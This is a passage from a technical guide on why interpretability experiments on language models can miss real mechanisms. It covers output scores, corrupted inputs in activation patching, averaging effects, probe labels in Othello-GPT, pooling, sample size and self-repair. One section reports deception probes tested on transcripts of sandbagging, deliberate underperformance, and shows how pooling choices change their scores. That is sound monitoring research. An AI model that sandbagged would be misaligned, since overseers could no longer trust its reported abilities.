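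Averaging over tokens also dilutes effects. If an intervention lowers the log probability of one token by 2 in a ten-token answer, the average falls by only 0.2. It is better to use answers of equal length that differ in one token and score only that token.

### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested both methods on three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 models. To measure probabilities directly, they compared those of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". To test prompting, they used three kinds of prompt that asked for a judgement, and scored the answers "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2".

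Direct measurement gave the best results, with a few exceptions. The smallest model, for example, predicted words best when given an instruction. Prompting a model to choose between two sentences worked better than asking about each one separately. The further a task and prompt were from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on such prompts is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule of grammar, because answering also requires interpreting the question and reporting the result.

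*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) later tested whether this extra burden is heavier for weaker models, using 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It repeated the comparison between questions and probabilities, and also compared letting the model write an answer with checking which of several supplied answers had the highest probability under the model.

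Models usually scored worse under the more demanding method, and the gap was larger for smaller models in three of the four areas tested: analogies, predicting words, and judging grammar. In the fourth, problems with a tempting wrong answer, the gap did not vary significantly with model size. Checkpoints from one model's training showed a similar pattern, with abilities appearing earlier under the less demanding method. A researcher who used only the harder method might therefore conclude that a mechanism appeared later in training than it did.

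A less demanding score can also overstate a model's ability. On the problems with a tempting wrong answer, small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other, unusual answers much higher probabilities. A score that compares only the right answer with the tempting one would count this as success.

All of these models are old, and Hu and Frank used only models without instruction training. The later results on chat models don't contradict the earlier ones. Reading the text of Gemma-7b-Inst gave a higher score than measuring its probabilities, but those probabilities were for a letter in a template, which is itself a demanding way to answer. The score should fit the way the model expresses the information.

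*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) has a newer example. The prompt asked whether a number would exceed a threshold, and the logits for "Yes" and "No" failed a control with known expected values, even though the intervention had worked. The researchers attributed the failure to the question format. When they instead measured the probabilities of different continuations of the sequence, those probabilities tracked the expected values.

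### Choosing a score before the run

A short pilot without any intervention is enough to settle most of these choices:

1. Decide what the claim is about. For a claim about what users will see, score the text. For a claim about an internal mechanism, use a continuous score, normally the logit difference or its version for several spellings.
2. Record the first token the model produces for each prompt, and take the token numbers from that model's own tokenizer. If the chosen spellings hold less than about 90% of the probability, add spellings or change the prompt.
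3. Calculate the largest rise and fall the score allows, and compare both with the likely detection threshold. If a real effect would have to use up most of the available range, as in the case of head 11.10, choose another score.
4. Run a positive control on the score, such as a change in the right answer. Read some of the text by hand to check the extraction rule.
5. Save the text and the individual logits. Jayakumar and Thilak had kept only which of two logits was higher, so they could not work out later how far apart the logits were.
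6. Name one main score in advance and report the others beside it.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many scores, because this takes little effort and disagreements between the scores are informative. But trying many scores, like trying many prompts, makes a false positive more likely, so a positive result on a secondary score needs a new test on new data.

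## Checking the dataset and the contrast between inputs

The dataset can contain the wrong comparison even when the prompt and the score are good. In activation patching, each item is a pair of inputs, and patching a component has no effect unless its activation differs between them. Researchers usually average the effect over many pairs, which can hide a mechanism that works on only some of them.

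### Patching measures a difference

Suppose a head in GPT-2 small promotes the second name in the sentence. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", it adds 2 to the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". The usual corrupted sentence replaces the second "John" with "Mary". This leaves the first two names in the same order, so the head still adds 2. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run therefore replaces the activation with an identical one, and the output doesn't change.

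Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works this out for a simplified model whose components add their contributions independently. If a component contributes *c*(clean) in one run and *c*(corrupted) in the other, then in the corrupted run

effect of patching = *c*(clean) − *c*(corrupted)

effect of ablation = −*c*(corrupted).

For the head above, these are 0 and −2, so ablation detects it and patching doesn't. The reverse can also happen. In an example by Khemais, a component contributes 1 in the clean run and −0.5 in the corrupted run, where the total score is −1. Patching raises the total to 0.5, which changes the answer, while ablation raises it only to −0.5, which doesn't. In a real model the formulas are approximate because later components respond to the change, but replacing an activation with an identical one has exactly zero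 effect in any model.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) argues that the internal states an experiment reaches determine which mechanisms it can tell apart, before anyone looks at the output. Choosing a corrupted input therefore means choosing what to look for. The table below extends one by Heimersheim and Nanda. Its clean sentence has the names in the order John, Mary, John.

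| Names in the corrupted sentence | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is right and where it stands |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is right, but not where it stands |
| Mary, John, John | Where the right name stands, but not which name it is |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | Anything that depends on the names |

The head that favours the second name shows up in the second and third rows but not in the first. In the third row, the right answer is "Mary" in both sentences, so their logit differences are almost the same. The researcher should therefore measure the raw change in the logit difference rather than the fraction of the gap restored.

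Changing everything, as in the last row, isn't always the safest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because these show what each component responds to, and large ones for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. Large changes also make the result depend more on the direction of patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by their effects in each direction. When the corrupted sentence swapped the names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. A null result from a large change in one direction is therefore a good reason to try the other.

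### Which word to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda tested two of these choices on the same circuit in 2023. They first corrupted the second "John" and detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever score they used and whether they replaced the name or added noise to it. They then left the second "John" alone and corrupted the other two names, giving sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". Five of the six combinations of corruption and score now detected all three name movers. The exception was replacing the names and scoring by probability, which detected only head 9.9.

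The second corruption was not simply better, because it missed heads that the first had found. These are the results for replaced names, scored by the logit difference:

| Kind of head | Second "John" replaced | First "John" and "Mary" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Negative name movers | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The structure of the circuit may explain this. When the earlier names are Alice and Bob, restoring the S-inhibition heads can only change which of those two names the name movers copy. "Mary" is no longer in the sentence, so this has little effect on the "Mary" minus "John" score. Restoring a name mover's own output affects the score directly because that output already contains "Mary".

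With the first corruption, restoring one name mover leaves the other two copying "John", whereas restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect all three. The large effects of the S-inhibition heads also increased the spread of effects across all heads, which raised the detection threshold. This is probably part of the reason two name movers went undetected. Zhang and Nanda suggest that each corruption traces different information, and recommend trying several.

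### Noise or a replaced name

When Zhang and Nanda used noise to corrupt a word, they added random numbers to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. Adding noise is convenient because it doesn't require a second sentence, but it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

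On clean sentences, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". When another name replaced the second "John", the attention pattern was the same, but with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise, the name movers attended almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the clean logit difference under noise, compared with 1.04 after the name was replaced. A researcher who used only noise would have underestimated how much of the behaviour depends on these heads. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also damaged other information reaching the name movers, which restoring the S-inhibition heads could not correct.

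Noise can also hide components altogether. In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. More thorough methods had already identified heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. Using the logit difference as the metric, the researchers found all four by patching when they replaced "45" with "01". When they used noise instead, they found only 7.10 and 9.1 of the four, along with several heads that the earlier work had not reported.

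Adding noise can be more sensitive than replacing words, though. In GPT-2 XL, the peak that researchers take as a sign of stored facts was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced names, where it was barely visible. Zhang and Nanda prefer replacement because it keeps the model's inputs normal, but they do not dismiss the higher peaks as illusions.

### Corruptions that the model undoes

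A corruption can also fail because the model recovers from it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and in small transformers trained only on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They damaged the inputs without changing the right answer, for instance by misspelling words or replacing numbers. The models, including the small ones, often still answered correctly.

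To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck patched clean activations into the run on the damaged input. At layer 0 of a ten-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an undamaged one. By layers 3 and 4, patching the damaged positions had almost no effect, and patching the undamaged ones had more. In the last layers, nearly all the effect was at the final token. The pretrained models showed the same general pattern, although the shift happened at different depths for different tasks. A researcher who patched only the damaged words in a middle layer could therefore get a null result, even though the same patch a few layers earlier would have had a large effect.

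Patching can also have little effect when the model recovers completely from the damage, because the activations it swaps are then nearly the same. In the ten-layer model, when the answer was right despite the damage, the activations at the final token had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those from the clean run (1 means they point in the same direction). When the answer was wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Any mechanism that acts after the recovery also receives almost normal input, so the experiment hardly disturbs it. The difference in similarity was less consistent in the pretrained models, so it is safer to measure it than to assume it.

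A model can undo a corruption when the rest of the input determines what is missing. In 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, it can infer from the other numbers that the 9 should be an 8, and it can often work out a misspelled word from context. It has no such clue when the second "John" is changed to "Mary", because the result is an ordinary sentence with a different right answer. Noise is riskier than this kind of swap, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise only slightly weaker than the usual level can let the model recover the answer.

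The simplest check is to compare the clean and corrupted scores before patching anything. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, kept only pairs in which the clean score was above 0 and the corruption lowered it by more than 0.5. The results then apply only to inputs on which the corruption worked, so a paper should report how many pairs it left out.

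### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the score by 0.5 on a fifth of the items and does nothing on the rest. The average effect is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the measured effect also varies randomly from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.3, the overall standard deviation is about 0.36. With 50 items, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.36 / √50 = 0.14, so the experiment could easily miss the average effect of 0.1. Testing only the ten items that use the mechanism would be enough to detect it, because the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 × 0.3 / √10 = 0.27, well below the 0.5 effect on those items.

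A larger sample would eventually reveal a diluted effect, and it is also more likely to include at least one relevant input. If a mechanism operates on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Cancellation is worse because more data can make the null result look stronger. If a head raises the score by 0.4 on half the items and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average is zero however many items there are. With the same random variation and 1,000 items, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 0.026 on either side of zero. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, even though the head affects the score on every item. A standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would be a warning sign.

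This could happen with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues found that one of them, head 9.9, receives signals pointing in partly opposite directions, depending on the order of the names. With "John and Mary", a signal marks "Mary" as the second of a pair. With "Mary and John", that signal would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition. A researcher who averaged the two signals into one direction and ablated it might see little effect on either kind of sentence. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but Franco and colleagues measured the opposition between the signals directly.

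Averaging absolute values prevents cancellation, but it gives a positive number even for pure noise. If a head has no effect and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average absolute value would be 0.24, so researchers need a control head for comparison. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that effects of opposite sign can cancel when researchers add them over token positions, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured this in five models and found that it removed only 7–13% of the total.

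A high overall score does not rule out a mixture of mechanisms either. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit reproduced 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on the boxes, roughly matching or beating circuits found on each task alone. Yet the circuit found on arithmetic alone failed completely on the boxes, and the one found on boxes alone reproduced only 12% of the performance on arithmetic. The combined circuit contained parts of both mechanisms, but its score did not show this.

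### Recall, cues and guesswork

A model can complete similar-looking factual prompts using different mechanisms. Saynova and colleagues collected prompts that a model answers by recall or from cues, such as a Swedish-sounding name, along with two other groups. In the guesswork group, the model gave an answer of the right type, such as a city, but only for one wording of the question. The generic text group contained Wikipedia sentences whose next word was not a fact.

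They ran causal tracing on each group in GPT-2 XL. In a second test, they blocked attention from the final token to the subject, nine layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

| Group | Where restoring an MLP helped most | Fall when attention to the subject was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Middle layers, last token of the subject | 80% |
| Cues | No position stood out | Little or none |
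| Guesswork | Late layers, final token | 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers, final token | 7% |

An earlier study by Geva and colleagues reported a fall of about 60% when attention to the subject was blocked. Saynova and colleagues suggest that its dataset mixed recall with guesswork, so the result averaged the two, and 60% is midway between their own figures for each. Someone testing whether the model looks up facts from the subject's name would find clear evidence of it in the recall examples and almost none in the guesswork examples.

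A mechanism can still be visible in results averaged over a mixed dataset. The recall peak remained in the dataset that mixed recall, cues and guesswork, so recall looked typical even of items that did not use it. Saynova and colleagues think the recall items may have dominated the average because the model was more confident about them. A weaker mechanism, or one used on fewer items, could have disappeared from the average.

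The groups seem to differ item by item as well as on average. A small classifier that saw only the causal tracing results for one item identified that item's group 72–78% of the time in three models, where chance is 25%. But the groups are not pure, because the filters for cues miss some cases and the cue group itself combines guesses based on a person's name with guesses based on the prompt's wording. The cue group's flat tracing result could therefore also be partly an average over different mechanisms.

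### A procedure for checking the dataset

For most patching experiments, these checks need only a few extra runs:

1. Keep the items on which the model succeeds, and report how many you drop. With two possible names, a model that guesses is right half the time, so test each item in several wordings. Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings.
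2. Split the items by how the model could have succeeded. For facts, this means separating recall from cues. For John and Mary, it means separating the two name orders. Choose the groups before looking at the effects.
3. Write at least two corruptions that change different words. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* does this for multiple-choice questions by changing either the letter of the right option or its content.
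4. Check that each corruption lasts. Compare the clean and corrupted scores, then compare the two activations at the place you intend to patch. If they are nearly identical, a null result there says nothing about whether the component matters.
5. Plot the effect for every item before averaging, next to the same plot for a control head. A second cluster, a long tail or an unusually wide spread suggests that the items don't all use the same mechanism.

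If the plot shows unexpected clusters, Rai and colleagues' method may help explain them. It estimates which connections in the model matter for each item, groups items with similar patterns, and searches for a circuit in each group. They tested it on seven pairs of task variants whose circuits did not transfer in either direction. In each pair, 87–100% of the items fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits from these groups clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, but random groups also showed some separation in two pairs. When the variants' circuits did transfer, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Groups found this way are therefore hypotheses to test on new items.

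## Checking a probe's labels, position and form

Even with a good dataset, a probe can miss a representation if the researcher chooses unsuitable labels, reads the wrong tokens, trains the wrong kind of classifier or gives it too few examples. The best-known case of labels hiding a representation comes from a model trained on the board game Othello.

### The Othello case

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each given only as a list of the squares played, such as "A4". The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

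The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so the activations seemed likely to contain some trace of the board. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which scores each option by a weighted sum of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

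*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" is the colour of the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
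| Linear | Empty, mine, yours | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, suppose the model represents a disc on a given square by adding a vector +*v* to its activations if the disc belongs to the player about to move, and −*v* if it belongs to the opponent.

| Player to move | Black disc | White disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +*v* | −*v* |
| White | −*v* | +*v* |

Turns alternate, so a disc of either colour contributes +*v* about half the time and −*v* the other half, which averages to zero. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) gives the general condition that a concept is linearly decodable when the mean activation changes with its value. Here the mean is the same for both colours. If the two colours are equally common, logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does best by setting all its weights to zero, however many games it is trained on. With the new labels, the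 means are +*v* and −*v*, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

A nonlinear probe can still recover the colour by combining whose turn it is with whether the disc belongs to that player. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, an informal account of the discovery, Nanda speculates that the original nonlinear probe did this. The clue was a neuron that, on odd moves, responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, and on even moves responded to the same pair with the colours swapped. Nanda then trained one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both worked well, and their directions were nearly opposite.

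Whenever a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, it is worth splitting the data by a variable that might reverse the sign, such as whose turn it is or the order of two names, and training a linear probe on each part. If the two probes' directions are opposite, the labels need changing.

It helped that Nanda already thought models usually represent features as directions, and that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing its answer from an underlying linear representation. But the evidence came from the new probes and an intervention. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

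### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The 75% accuracy of the black-and-white probe may look like partial success, but a probe can score well just because the answer is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each score with two reference points. The floor is the best score that chosen simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

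(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a numerical target *T*, the score is usually *R*², the fraction of the target's variance that the predictions explain. If *O* stands for the simple features, the floor is

1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*),

where the numerator is the average variance that remains once *O* is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of *O*.

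For Othello, Garg set the floor with a classifier that used only who placed each disc and how long ago, ignoring all flips. It got 80% of the squares right. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below the floor, so its share of the headroom between floor and ceiling was about −30%. Disc placement alone can therefore explain its accuracy. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 98.6% against a floor of 81%, recovering 92% of the headroom. The black-and-white probe's low score therefore shows only that this probe, with these labels, detected nothing beyond the simple features.

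A falling score can be just as misleading. Garg trained small transformers to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The best method gives each study the weight

1 / (σ² + τ²),

where σ² is the study's own sampling variance, which the model sees, and τ² is how much the true effects vary between studies, which it has to infer. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, then repeated the test on data in which sampling noise dominated. *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the model's prediction error rose at least twelvefold. This looks as if the representation had broken down.

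| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Dominated by sampling noise | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The noisier studies contained less information about τ², so no method could have scored above 0.47. The model recovered about the same share of the available information as before. Garg could calculate these limits exactly because the data came from a known formula. Such limits can rarely be calculated exactly for real text.

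A null result may be weak evidence about the model when headroom is small, whether because the floor is high or because the ceiling is low. If the floor is 0.90 and the ceiling 0.93, even a perfect representation adds only 0.03, which may be less than the minimum detectable effect. Garg found this problem in published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 0.94–0.98, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversations scored 0.92–0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so probing them could neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

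Different test data can give a probe room to outperform a classifier that uses only wording. In two datasets of statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty", wording alone predicted truth with 97–99% accuracy. Garg trained the same kind of wording classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, where its accuracy fell to 49%. Published probes trained and tested in this way scored 97%, so they had detected something beyond wording.

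Noisy labels also limit how well a probe can score. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-20B's activations, taken just before it answered maths problems, to predict how hard each problem was. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with labels based on students' results, but only 0.40 with labels based on the model's own success rate at its highest reasoning setting. The paper estimated each success rate from just five attempts, so even a perfect representation of the true rate could not have matched the labels exactly. A classifier that used only the problems' words scored 0.74 on the students' labels and 0.25 on the model's. The activations therefore improved on the words by more for the model's labels (0.15) than for the students' (0.09), despite the lower score.

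These shares are only as reliable as the floor and ceiling used to calculate them. For published language-model probes, Garg had to set the ceiling at 1, which makes the recovered share look smaller. A better classifier of the simple features would raise the floor, and choosing different features would change what the share measures. It is best to choose the features before seeing the probe's score and to report the floor and raw score along with the share.

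### Token position and pooling

A model may not have computed an answer yet at the token the researcher probes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, writing the units digit first. Some models produced the answer one digit at a time, others as a single token. In the digit-by-digit models, probes at the "=" sign could decode the units digit, but the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance at every layer. Yet models with fully digit-by-digit tokenization got every test sum right. They seem to work out each digit only when they need it. In the models that wrote the whole answer at once, probes could decode all three digits at "=" by the last layer.

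If the right token is unknown, a researcher can probe several tokens separately or combine them (pooling). The main options have different weaknesses.

| Pooling rule | What the probe reads | When it can miss a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | One activation | The model no longer holds the signal there, or does not hold it yet |
| Mean | The average over all tokens | Only a few tokens carry the signal |
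| Maximum | The highest value of each activation coordinate, or the highest token score | A few outliers dominate |
| Attention | A weighted average with learned weights | There are too few examples to learn the weights |

Averaging over tokens can weaken or strengthen a signal, depending on how many tokens carry it. Suppose one token out of 50 carries the signal, and the noise is independent across tokens. Averaging divides the signal by 50 but the noise only by √50, or about 7, so the signal becomes about seven times weaker relative to the noise. If all 50 tokens carry the signal, it becomes about seven times stronger instead. The best rule can also depend on the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in text, whereas maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content.

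The pooling rule can reverse the apparent effect of another change. In September 2026, one researcher trained deception probes on role-played conversations and tested them on transcripts that mixed honest answers with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researcher then replaced each answer with a fixed sentence, "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the chosen option. For 912 answers, with activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the AUROC changed as follows.

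| Tokens averaged | Original answer | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the fixed sentence improved the probe, and someone who saw only the second would conclude that it made the probe worse. The cause is unclear because the replacement also removed the reasoning in the original answers, and each pooling rule had a separately trained probe. The test also used only one fixed sentence and one final model. Still, the result shows that a report has to state which tokens the researcher averaged, both in training and in testing.

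The score of 0.221 is well below chance, so the probe usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones, and reversing its output would give 0.779. A researcher who checks only whether the score exceeds 0.5 would mistake this for a null result. The reversed probe would need testing on new data before anyone relied on it as a detector.

Pooling can also fail for more mundane reasons. Researchers sometimes compare two texts that are identical except for their last token, such as a claim followed by "true" or "false". A language model's activations at earlier tokens cannot depend on later ones, so they are the same in both texts and cancel when the researcher subtracts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that the mean-pooled difference is then the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens in the text. It adds no information and makes the same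 signal look smaller in longer texts.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), average pooling at first scored near chance because of rounding. The classifier compared two scores in the thousands that differed by only about 1, but neighbouring bfloat16 values of that size are 8 to 16 apart. The researchers switched to a more precise format and corrected the results.

A probe trained at one position may also fail at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports worse results from scoring every token with a direction learned at the last token and keeping the highest score. The paper rightly concludes only that the direction does not transfer, because a probe trained on all the tokens might have done better.

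### Sample size and the form of the probe

Most texts in a realistic dataset may not mention the property a probe is meant to detect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes that predict a demographic group, such as men or women, from activations. They tested four kinds of group in each of six models. When every sentence mentioned the group, the linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all 24 cases. When only 30% of sentences mentioned it and the probes had 300 sentences, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

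Much of this drop is unavoidable. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other. Suppose the probe ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two sentences mentions its group, and guesses otherwise. If a fraction α of sentences do so, the best possible AUROC is

1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

For α = 0.3 this is 0.755, and the real probes came fairly close. For α = 0.05 it is only 0.549. With 300 test sentences, half from each group, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of 0.033, so an AUROC must reach about 0.555 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even the best possible probe would usually give a null result. Detecting this effect 80% of the time would take about 870 test sentences, and more if the probe is imperfect.

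The probe also needs enough training examples to find the right direction. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could predict if a model would correct an error. It used 30 maths tasks under five conditions, giving 150 activation vectors of 8,192 numbers each. The probe's accuracy was 0.573, the same as always choosing the more common outcome. This result doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the averaged final-layer activations do not linearly carry the outcome. Even if all 150 outcomes were independent, the probe would have needed a true accuracy of about 0.67 to have an 80% chance of beating that baseline. A probe that accurate would also be hard to learn from only 30 tasks.

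A more flexible probe can find relationships that a linear one cannot, but it usually needs more data. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. But in Hai and Li's experiments, the linear probes detected the group in 69 of 72 settings, while the two kinds of nonlinear probe detected it in only 46 and 53. The nonlinear probes' extra flexibility mostly went into fitting noise in the 300 training sentences.

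Lugoloobi and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes on GPT-OSS-20B and got mixed results. One pair of probes predicted whether the model's most common answer in five attempts would be right, and the other pair predicted its success rate on a different set of problems.

| Reasoning setting | Right or wrong: linear | Right or wrong: nonlinear | Success rate: linear | Success rate: nonlinear |
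|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The scores are AUROC for the right-or-wrong task and rank correlation for the success-rate task. At the high setting, the nonlinear probe scored 0.76 and the linear probe only 0.64, which suggests that the linear probe missed information that was still there. But the nonlinear probe did slightly worse than the linear one at the medium setting, and far worse at predicting the success rate. A researcher who used only one kind of probe could have underestimated the signal in one of the two tasks.

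Garg's Othello results also show that a more flexible probe can need more data. With about 4,700 positions per square, the nonlinear probe for black and white scored 0.892, compared with roughly 0.98 in the original study, which used more data. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 0.986 with the smaller sample. A sensible approach is to train both kinds of probe on a quarter, a half and all of the data. If a probe's score on held-out data is still rising when it uses all the data, a null result is weak evidence until the probe has been trained on more examples.

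### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

The usual objection to nonlinear probes is that a powerful enough classifier could compute a feature that the model itself doesn't. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. A probe that recovered the moves from the activations could therefore, in principle, compute the board and get a high score even if the model had never computed it, which would be a false positive.

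Li and colleagues tested this by training the same probes on a network with random weights. Its activations preserve some information about the moves, but the network has learned nothing about Othello.

| Probe for black and white | Lowest error, random network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

If the nonlinear probe had worked out the board from the moves alone, it should also have done well on the random network. It did not, so training must have made the board much easier to recover. The objection was still partly right, because the probe probably combined two simpler features to get the colour. The random baseline shows that the model did most of the computation, but not that it stored the result in the form the probe reported.

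The baseline needs checking as well. Nanda and colleagues report about 35% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, although Li and colleagues could get about 53% by always answering "empty". The random-network probe was probably poorly fitted, and in a closer comparison such a low baseline could make a trained model look better than it is. This hardly matters here, since the probe reached 99.6% with the new labels.

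Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, test how much a probe can memorise. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, most of its success could be memorisation. The 97% would be much more convincing if the probe scored only 60% on random labels.

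Linear probes need these controls too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can read out almost any smooth target from a large enough set of random nonlinear features. Using only linear probes does not rule out false positives, and in the Othello case it would have produced a false negative. With the black and white labels, the linear probe was barely more accurate on the trained network than on the random one, so a researcher who had not also tried a nonlinear probe would have had little reason to look further.

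Another way to avoid the objection is to do without a trained classifier. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. The aligned features were very similar, even when the method had no matched pairs of positions to learn from. This is good evidence that the models learned a common structure, which Yuan and Søgaard argue includes the layout of the board. It is weaker evidence about the colour of any particular disc, and reading that colour still requires a probe with the right labels.

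## Checking interventions for compensation and approximation error

Ablation and patching test a component by changing it, so they don't depend on a probe's labels. They can still miss a real mechanism if other components make up for the change, or if the researcher estimates the effect with a fast but inaccurate approximation. The compensation can be large, as it is for the name movers in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output in the task about John and Mary.

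### Self-repair

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated all three name movers at once, and the mean logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup name movers made up for much of the loss, as their direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

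To confirm that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

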